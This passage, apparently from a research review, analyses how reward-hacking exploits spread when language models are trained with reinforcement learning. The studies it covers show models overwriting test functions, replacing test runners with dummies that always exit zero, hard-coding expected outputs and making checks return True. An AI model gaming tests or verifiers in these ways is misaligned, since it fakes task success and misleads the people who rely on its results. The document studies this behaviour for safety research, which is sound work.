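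| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct answers, and accuracy then levelled off. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if they were common at the start and usually faded if they were rarer.

When the required fragment was "reason step by", the model stopped solving the problem and repeated the instructions from its prompt over and over. Those instructions are the same for every question, so training produced a nearly fixed output even though the verifier required only a constant fragment.

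#### How often is often enough?

A universal exploit has no effect if the policy never samples it. In one case, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, never produced the trigger "python" during training, and its learning curve resembled the one for a perfect verifier.

But "let me verify" shows that occasional samples aren't enough either. The verifier accepted the phrase on every prompt, the starting model used it in about one response in seventeen, and all prompts trained the same parameters, yet the policy did not learn to use it. Egashira and colleagues attribute this to correct answers not reinforcing the phrase. That can't be the whole explanation, because the verifier rewarded every response that contained it. Perhaps correct answers, which were more common at the start, increased faster. Once nearly all responses pass, training puts little pressure on the policy to favour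 one kind over another.

Moya and colleagues derive a condition that would produce such a threshold. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the average gradients that make correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses more likely, and let q be the share of errors among accepted responses. That share grows when

`(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0`

The first term is positive if learning to prefer correct responses over rejected ones also favours errors over correct responses. For example, learning to write short, valid Python might raise the probability of `sys.exit(0)` more than that of a real vowel counter. The second term is never negative, and it grows with q. If the first term is −0.2 and the squared distance is 1, errors become less likely relative to correct responses while they make up less than 20% of accepted responses, and more likely above that. The gradients change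 during training, so the threshold would move.

Other experiments confirm that the starting frequency affects the outcome but doesn't determine it. When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models without showing them any hacks first, only two learned to exploit the number game. They also fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 examples, of which 5, 10 or 20% contained hacks. Models that had seen more hacks began hacking earlier in reinforcement learning. Llama-3.2-3B ended at a hacking rate of about 80% after all three mixtures, whereas Qwen2.5-3B reached only about 19% after the 5% mixture and roughly half after the others. These rates include both fixed edits to the check and edits that depend on the problem.

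*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded when at least half of the responses first exploited a loophole in 325 training runs on LeetCode problems. A policy that hacked more often before training sometimes reached this point later than one that hacked less. Even for the same starting policy, the timing varied with the learning rate, the order of the prompts and the number of responses sampled per prompt, with more responses bringing it on sooner. Presenting easy problems before hard ones made hacking worse. A tester who knows only how often the starting model exploits loopholes therefore can't predict when half of the responses will do so.

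#### A fault that works only some of the time

Egashira and colleagues also made the "python" fault unreliable, so that it accepted only some of the wrong answers containing the word. When it accepted 80% of them, the collapse was no longer complete. Qwen's accuracy fell at first but began to recover after about 100 steps. When it accepted 50%, neither model exploited the fault, and training went almost as well as with a perfect verifier.

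The results are consistent with comparing the exploit's average reward to the model's pass rate. If writing "python" earns an average reward of 0.8, it does better than the starting model's sums, which are right about a fifth of the time, but worse than reliably correct answers. Gupta and Joshi instead attribute the result at 50% to a conditional advantage that is too low. However, that measure depends only on whether the sampled responses are truly correct, so making the fault less reliable doesn't change the measure's initial value.

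### Whether rewards carry over in language models

Language models use the same parameters for every prompt, so the premise of shared parameters needs no test. How rewarding a response on one prompt changes its probability on another is less obvious, because the effect could be weak or even negative.

Two measurements of ordinary training give little support for a strong general effect. *Harmony in Diversity* (2026) found that training on one prompt could help or hurt performance on another, and that these effects added up to almost zero across five domains, so either most of them are weak or they cancel out. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) compared the gradients of correct and incorrect responses, on the same prompt and across a whole batch, and found little interference between them.

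We can't infer much about exploits from either result. An average near zero across ordinary responses is compatible with a strong positive effect for one unusual string. Similar gradients for correct and incorrect responses could come from a common format. Any part of K that is equal for all responses to a prompt drops out of the drift equation, because a constant has zero covariance with the reward.

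The behaviour of trained models on new prompts is better evidence. In the arithmetic experiments, each question appeared only once during training, so the models could not have learned the "python" behaviour separately on each one. Rewards on earlier questions must have made it more likely on later ones. Similarly, in the run that ended in "Thought Process:", the policy gave that response to almost every new question. These results show that the effect of rewards can carry over to new prompts for a fixed phrase or a habit, but not how strongly it does so for an arbitrary string.

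Deng and colleagues' simulator also allows for carry-over. For each prompt, it tracks the probabilities of a correct response, a hack and anything else, and outcomes on one prompt can change the probabilities on the others. After fitting it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, they used it to predict when hacking would take over in a 4-billion-parameter model. The median prediction was off by 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate based on five runs of the larger model. This result tests the simulator as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the links between prompts contributed to its accuracy.

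### Identical text and shared computation

The argument is strongest for a response that the verifier accepts on nearly every prompt, that the policy already writes fairly often, and that can become more common before correct answers saturate the reward. In the multiplication study, such a response is always one identical string. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that they planted the errors in the starting model instead of waiting for the policy to discover them.

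However, the drift equation requires the gradients of the responses on two prompts to align, and the responses themselves can be worded differently. This is why Li and colleagues define coherence by how the model computes a response.

The measurements fit this definition. When the same wrong string was accepted for every prompt, its gradients on different prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.29, where 1 means identical directions. The figure was 0.03 for correct answers and 0.02 for wrong strings that differed from prompt to prompt. The low figure for correct answers suggests the model computes each product largely separately.

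The experiment can't show whether the identical wording or the common computation matters, because the universal string has both.

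## Whether the learnability argument extends to procedures

A model that copies test values may use the same internal steps on every task, but it writes different text each time. With the universal string, both the steps and the text stay the same.

Most of the learnability argument still applies to copying. A verifier can accept copied values on most prompts, the policy may already copy occasionally, and the same parameters produce every response. But the premise that a reward on one prompt makes the exploit more likely on others now holds only under certain conditions. Rewarding a copied table on one task makes copying more likely on another only if the reward strengthens whatever the model used to build the table and the model would build the next table the same way.

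### A hundred answers to copy

Here is an invented example, with numbers that come from no experiment. There are 100 prompts, and each displays a different one of 100 possible answers. The answer displayed on prompt x, written a(x), is wrong, but the verifier accepts it and nothing else. The policy gives answer y the probability

`π(y | x) ∝ exp(v_y + w × 1[y = a(x)])`

The term 1[y = a(x)] equals 1 if y is the displayed answer and 0 otherwise. So v_y affects the answer y on every prompt, while w affects whichever answer the prompt displays. All 101 parameters start at zero, so the policy initially chooses uniformly and copies the displayed answer 1% of the time.

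Raising w makes copying more likely on every prompt. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to w is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 on each prompt, so the average is also 0.0099. The gradient with respect to v_y is 0.0099 on the one prompt that displays y and −0.01 × 0.01 = −0.0001 on each of the other 99, so the average is exactly zero.

Now suppose that the verifier instead accepts one fixed answer, k, on all 100 prompts. The starting gradients in the two cases are:

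| Parameter | Copying earns the reward | The fixed answer k earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| w | 0.0099 | 0 |
| v_k | 0 | 0.0099 |
| Each of the other 99 v's | 0 | −0.0001 |

Both exploits start at the same frequency and work on every prompt, and the policy learns the procedure about 1% more slowly than the constant.

This result depends on w. Without it, the policy can't respond to the prompt, and its copying rate stays at 1% whatever the other parameters are. If each prompt has its own parameters instead, the policy can learn to copy, but the gradient for each displayed answer is only 0.0099/100 = 0.000099, and nothing it learns carries over to a new prompt. A procedure is therefore as learnable as a constant if the model already has a feature for it, meaning something adjustable that favours the right response on every prompt. Otherwise, rewards from different prompts don't combine to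 reinforce the procedure.

A feature can also be weak, which we can model by multiplying w by a strength s in the formula. Training then increases copying at s² times the original speed, because both the gradient on w and the effect of any change in w are multiplied by s. At s = 0.1, copying grows no faster than it would with separate parameters for each prompt.

Copying is coherent in this example, in Li and colleagues' terms, even though the texts differ. The gradients for copied answers on two different prompts have a cosine similarity of about 0.49, which drops to −0.01 without w.

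Language models probably have strong features for repeating text from their prompts. Golechha and colleagues put the code for their three attacks into the prompt, but they suspected that the models might simply repeat it using induction circuits, components that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, so they also tried descriptions in English. Copying visible values may thus be one of the easiest procedures to learn, and results for copying might not extend to procedures that take more work.

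### Templates as single options

Ray ran two small optimisation experiments in which every procedure has a parameter like w by design. In one, the policy is a bandit, a learner that repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of options and gets only the reward as feedback. Each option is a template for a response, and the policy has one adjustable score per template. A template might give the correct number first and then a different final answer. The text it produces differs for each arithmetic problem, but a reward on any problem raises the same template's score.

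The bandit learned to exploit the faults in both buggy verifiers that Ray tried. In the final round, its average reward was 0.972 on mathematics and 1.000 on tool calls, but the stricter verifiers accepted only 16.9% and 17.8% of the responses. When the stricter verifiers set the reward, the bandit reached 0.906 and 0.916 with no exploits. The other experiment, which keeps the best-scoring templates and alters them, gave similar results. Random search also found an exploit within two attempts in 94 of 100 mathematics trials and 98 of 100 tool-call trials.

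The exploits here are mostly procedures. The experiments show that training can favour a procedure once it counts as a single option, but they can't show whether a language model would treat it as one. A bandit with a separate score for each finished text would have to learn the same fault again on every problem.

### Two models and two edits in Countdown-Code

In the number game that Khalifa and colleagues built, language models can use either kind of exploit. They can apply the fixed edit that makes the check return True, or they can change the target to fit each expression.

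Two models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to exploit the game without examples of hacking. The 3B model always changed the target. In one problem, the numbers were 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target was 57. The 3B model tried expressions that came to 29, 163 and 175, wrote that 175 was the closest it could get, and changed the target to 175. On the same problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was trained on the game after seeing some hacks, replaced the check and left the expression empty.

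The 3B model's behaviour counts against the idea that training always favours identical text when it is available. The edit that returns True would have passed on every problem, but the model learned a procedure instead. Li and colleagues suggest that Countdown-Code belongs at the universal end of their scale because its hack edits the test file and works on every problem. That description fits the 7B model well, but not the 3B model.

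However, the design doesn't isolate the effect of the kind of exploit. The two models differ in size and in whether they saw hacks first, and the team trained all the parameters of the 3B model but only a small set of added ones in the 7B model. The breakdown covers only the trained models, so it doesn't show how often each made either edit at the start. Changing the target is a small step from an honest attempt that reached the wrong number, so the 3B model may have done it more often from the beginning.

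The examples of hacking came from OpenAI's o4-mini. The team collected about 16,000 of its solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Roughly 190 of these were hacks. The hacks the team describes changed the verification logic or returned a hard-coded True, which is also what the 7B model learned to do. When the team removed the hacks and repeated the same reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of problems honestly. The examples therefore caused this model's hacking and probably determined its form.

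#### From editing the check to copying values

The trained models also hacked on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, although the team never trained them on it. The table gives the share of hacks among solutions that passed the visible tests. The column for fine-tuned models covers only the model whose rate is needed below.

| Model | Before training | After fine-tuning on o4-mini's solutions | After reinforcement learning on the number game |
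|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | | 3% | 17% |

On HumanEval, the models hacked the tests by hard-coding values. For example, a "largest divisor" function always returned 1 because both visible tests expected 1. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a disposition to exploit rewards rather than one technique. If so, rewarding one kind of exploit can make the other kind more likely, which would extend the learnability argument well beyond identical text.

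The monitor checked only for copied values and for fixed return values chosen to pass the visible tests, so it couldn't measure how often the models used other exploits. Because the rate covers only solutions that passed, it would also rise if training had made the models worse at writing honest solutions that pass.

The results of penalising hacks are harder to explain in the second way. The team penalised hacks in the number game by reducing their reward, and larger penalties lowered Qwen2.5-7B's hacking rate from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode problems. The penalties also preserved more honest ability in the number game, so some of the drop could come from better honest code. But the model never had to write either benchmark's programs in the number game, so whatever carried over can't have been a memorised response.

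### Overwriting the test function

*Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) is an earlier study of the coding loophole that Wong and colleagues later used, which lets a submission replace the function that runs the tests. Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of responses, or about once every four or five steps at 256 responses per step. Hacks still outnumbered correct solutions within about 80 to 100 steps in every run without a countermeasure.

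After 200 steps, 79% of the model's responses on evaluation problems were hacks. Another 14% solved the problem correctly but still defined a replacement test function. The model had no hints about the exploit beyond the function's name, and no examples of hacking.

The evaluation prompts used other names for the function, and the trained model used whichever name the prompt gave. It had therefore learned a procedure for this part of the exploit, not just memorised a definition of `run_tests`, even though a constant fragment would have been enough in training.

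In the invented example, this corresponds to displaying the same answer k on all 100 prompts. The parameters v_k and w then receive the same push of 0.0099 and grow together. On a new prompt that displays a different answer, the memorised answer and the copied one have nearly equal scores, so the policy should choose each about half the time. Qwen3-4B followed the new name much more consistently, presumably because using function names from the prompt is already normal in writing code.

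The body of the replacement function could be constant or specific to the task:

| Same text on any task | Text that depends on the task |
|---|---|
| Only `return` or `pass` | Hard-coded answers to a few tests |
| A comparison function that never raises an error | Incorrect tests that match the model's own solution |
| | Only the easy examples from the problem statement |

*Steering RL Training* doesn't count these variants separately, so it can't show whether the constant ones spread faster. In Wu and Tang's experiments with a similar loophole, the models moved from task-specific tests to a fixed print statement.

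A test of countermeasures in *Steering RL Training* gives some evidence that rewards carry over between different responses. With perfect labels, the team removed every successful hack from the training updates, so none could be reinforced directly. The final hacking rate still reached 0.9%, compared with about zero when the team penalised hacks instead. Attempts to replace the function also kept increasing. The paper attributes this to related behaviour that stayed in the training data, such as correct solutions that also replaced the function. The solutions differed from problem to problem, but the function name stayed the same, so the result doesn't show whether rewards carried over through a shared procedure or through shared text.

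### Twenty-six kinds of exploit

EleutherAI built a collection of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, each with its own faulty verifier. Reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters produced little hacking unless the prompt included instructions to hack. In one run, the gap between the faulty verifier's reward and a secure verifier's grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself. Many of the responses that contributed to that gap were genuine attempts with bugs that the tests missed.

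The team therefore fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 other types. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35%. Without that request, GPT-OSS used exploits about 25% of the time and Qwen less than 5%. EleutherAI suggests that this difference also explains the slow reinforcement learning, since Qwen models may not generalise a propensity to hack from one problem to another.

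But Qwen3-4B, from the same family, learned to replace the test function within 100 steps. The environments may explain the difference. Replacing the function works on every problem in *Steering RL Training*, whereas each of EleutherAI's verifiers is vulnerable to only one type of exploit. If the types were equally common, any one of them would work on only about 4% of problems. Unless the policy uses the hint to choose the right exploit, the failures would make it use that exploit less. EleutherAI did try different mixtures of exploits, so this may not be the whole explanation.

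#### Which exploits appeared first

The collection contains both kinds of exploit, as the list of mechanisms in EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* makes clear:

| What can stay the same | Examples |
|---|---|
| The text and the result | A magic phrase in a comment, an early exit, a custom validator that always returns True |
| The text, while the returned values vary | Code that reads the expected answer from a helper module, a file or the calling function |
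| Only the procedure | Typing in leaked test values, supplying tests that match the program's own wrong output |

In this follow-up, the team fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b on exploits and sampled its responses at various points during training. In about 10,000 attempts, the first checkpoint produced only two deliberate-looking exploits, each of a different type. One was the magic phrase, and the other returned an answer that the verifier leaked through a function argument. Four types didn't appear until checkpoint 25: the validator that always returns True and three ways of reading the expected answer while the program runs.

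All four late exploits can use nearly the same text on every problem, so constant text didn't guarantee an early start. EleutherAI notes that the late types were generally more complicated. But the comparison provides little evidence about purely strategy-level exploits, because the main analysis left out hard-coded values, which often came from poor code rather than deliberate cheating. The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning and included hints in every prompt, and the write-up is inconsistent about which problems were in the training set.

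The model's written reasoning raises another difficulty for the argument. At checkpoint 15, the reasoning behind 62.5% of the 56 successful exploits contained no word such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass". By checkpoint 44, this was true of only 16.7% of 192 successful exploits. EleutherAI says the early exploits look accidental. If early exploits in reinforcement learning are also accidental, rewards would strengthen whatever produced each one, which might differ from one problem to the next. The shared feature could then develop only later, once the model hacks deliberately.

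### Both kinds of exploit in larger models

Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 on various coding environments without giving either model documents about the exploits or examples of them. Many of the tasks are hard to hack with a memorised exploit because the tests run differently from task to task.

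In one environment, the only rule common to all tasks was that each test command must exit with status zero. Yudelson and Ivanov had expected no single exploit to work on every task, but both models found one by replacing the programs that run the tests, such as `bash` and `python`, with dummies that always exit with status zero.

This universal exploit didn't become the most common one. GPT-OSS most often overwrote the test files or read the expected outputs and returned them. Kimi most often typed the expected outputs into its code. Kimi's method is a strategy-level exploit in the strict sense, and the model learned it through reinforcement learning without any examples. The models favoured some of these methods even though they didn't work on every task.

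The result doesn't show that procedures are easier to learn than constants. Yudelson and Ivanov don't report how often each exploit occurred before training, and replacing `bash` is much less obvious than copying an expected value. They also think the universal exploit might have become dominant in a longer run.

The trained models hacked more often in new environments too, but not consistently. They often stopped after trying the first exploit they came up with. In a maze environment, the model could have found the file containing the reward function, but it rarely looked for it. When it did, it exploited the file successfully. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of tools, such as returning the expected output or forcing a successful exit, rather than a general drive for reward.

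Khalifa and colleagues draw a different conclusion from HumanEval. In terms of the invented example, Yudelson and Ivanov's models would have a separate w for each exploit, while the models trained on the number game would have one w for exploits in general. Either would be enough for a procedure to spread across tasks, but only a general feature would help a model use a procedure that training had never rewarded.

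The results of Golechha and colleagues show that constant text isn't enough to make an exploit learnable either. Their three attacks are nearly identical on every task, yet GPT-OSS 120b didn't learn them after reading synthetic documents about them. Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to be the reason, because models that had read the documents mentioned the attacks in 25 to 30% of answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0 to 7% for models that hadn't. In Yudelson and Ivanov's experiment, the same model learned several exploits without any documents, but the two experiments' environments and training settings differed in too many ways to identify the cause.

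### Frequency, ability and examples

All these results could reflect how often each model used an exploit before training, even if the constancy of the exploit's output made no difference. If the 3B model in Countdown-Code already changed targets more often than it changed checks, it would receive more rewards for changing targets. Similarly, a model will rarely try replacing `bash` but will often try returning a value it has just read. This is the most serious rival explanation, because none of the language-model experiments matches the starting frequencies of the two kinds of exploit.

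However, frequency doesn't fully explain learnability. Qwen3-4B attempted its exploit in fewer than one in a thousand responses but still learned it in every run. It also followed new function names, which it could not have learned to do from the frequency of the text `run_tests`. The starting frequency depends on whether we count a text or a procedure, and a procedure's frequency may be spread over thousands of different responses.

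Reasoning ability explains less, because it seems to limit which procedures are available to a model without determining which ones the model will use. A model must be able to carry out a procedure before it can learn it, which may partly explain why hacking rates were lower on LeetCode than on HumanEval. But even with its reasoning mode turned off, Qwen3-4B learned to replace the test function, and Qwen 3 32B was as good as GPT-OSS 20B at finding exploits on request. In Countdown-Code, Llama-3.1-8B didn't hack even after training on o4-mini's examples, although smaller models did.

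Examples have the clearest effect, since removing about 190 hacks from the training data prevented hacking in Qwen2.5-7B. They can raise an exploit's starting frequency (above 1% in the invented example) and can also strengthen the feature that produces it (a larger s). The Countdown-Code experiments change both together. But examples aren't necessary for learning procedures, because the 3B model and Kimi each learned one without them.

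### An experiment that would separate the two kinds

The missing experiment would give a constant and a procedure the same acceptance rate and the same starting frequency, and vary only whether the output stays the same. The multiplication setup of Li and colleagues would need few changes. The verifier would accept the correct product and one wrong answer on each prompt, with three versions of the wrong answer:

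| Version | Wrong answer to 3 × 8 | Wrong answer to 4 × 6 |
|---|---|---|
| One constant | 11 | 11 |
| A simple procedure: write the two factors side by side | 38 | 46 |
| The procedure's 64 answers, shuffled among the prompts | 57 | 29 |

Writing the factors side by side gives a different answer on each of the 64 prompts, and never the correct product. The shuffled version uses the same 64 strings but removes the rule that connects them to the prompts. If the procedure spreads like the constant while training suppresses the shuffled answers, shared computation is enough for amplification. If the procedure behaves like the shuffled answers, the constant's identical text was responsible for its amplification, at least in this small model. Some of the strings are correct products on other prompts, such as 45, which comes from 4 × 5 but is correct for 5 × 9, so the analysis would need to check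 those prompts separately.

One comparison by Li and colleagues comes close to testing this. In their main experiment, groups of eight prompts that shared a wrong answer also shared a first factor, so the model could work out the wrong answer from a single digit. In a second version, they assigned prompts to groups at random. The hack fraction rose by 0.0177 for each doubling of universality in the main experiment and by 0.0270 in the second version, so the simple rule gave no visible advantage. But these averages cover groups of every size, and supervised training had already taught the model the wrong answers in both versions.

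Matching the starting frequencies would be difficult. Li and colleagues trained one model to write, in equal proportions, a shared wrong string and a different wrong string for each prompt. The model gave the shared string a probability of about 1.5% and the prompt-specific strings about 1%. A network with shared parameters learns one repeated string more easily than 64 separate ones. Adjusting the proportions closed the average gap but not the gaps on individual prompts. The same problem would affect the shuffled answers, and perhaps the procedure.

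A larger version could use a language model and prompts that each display a random code word. Researchers would first fine-tune one model to answer with a fixed word 1% of the time and with the displayed word another 1% of the time. They would then train two copies, one with a verifier that accepts the fixed word and the other with a verifier that accepts the displayed word. Each response should be a single word, because in the "python" runs, rewarding one word also reinforced the text around it. Testing the second copy on new prompts with new code words would show whether it had learned to reproduce the displayed word or had memorised the training prompts.

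Testing harder procedures, such as writing the displayed word backwards, would then show how far the result extends. If they start at the same 1% but spread more slowly, the model's feature for them is probably weaker. Each comparison would need several learning rates, since a higher learning rate was enough to turn suppression into amplification in the multiplication runs.
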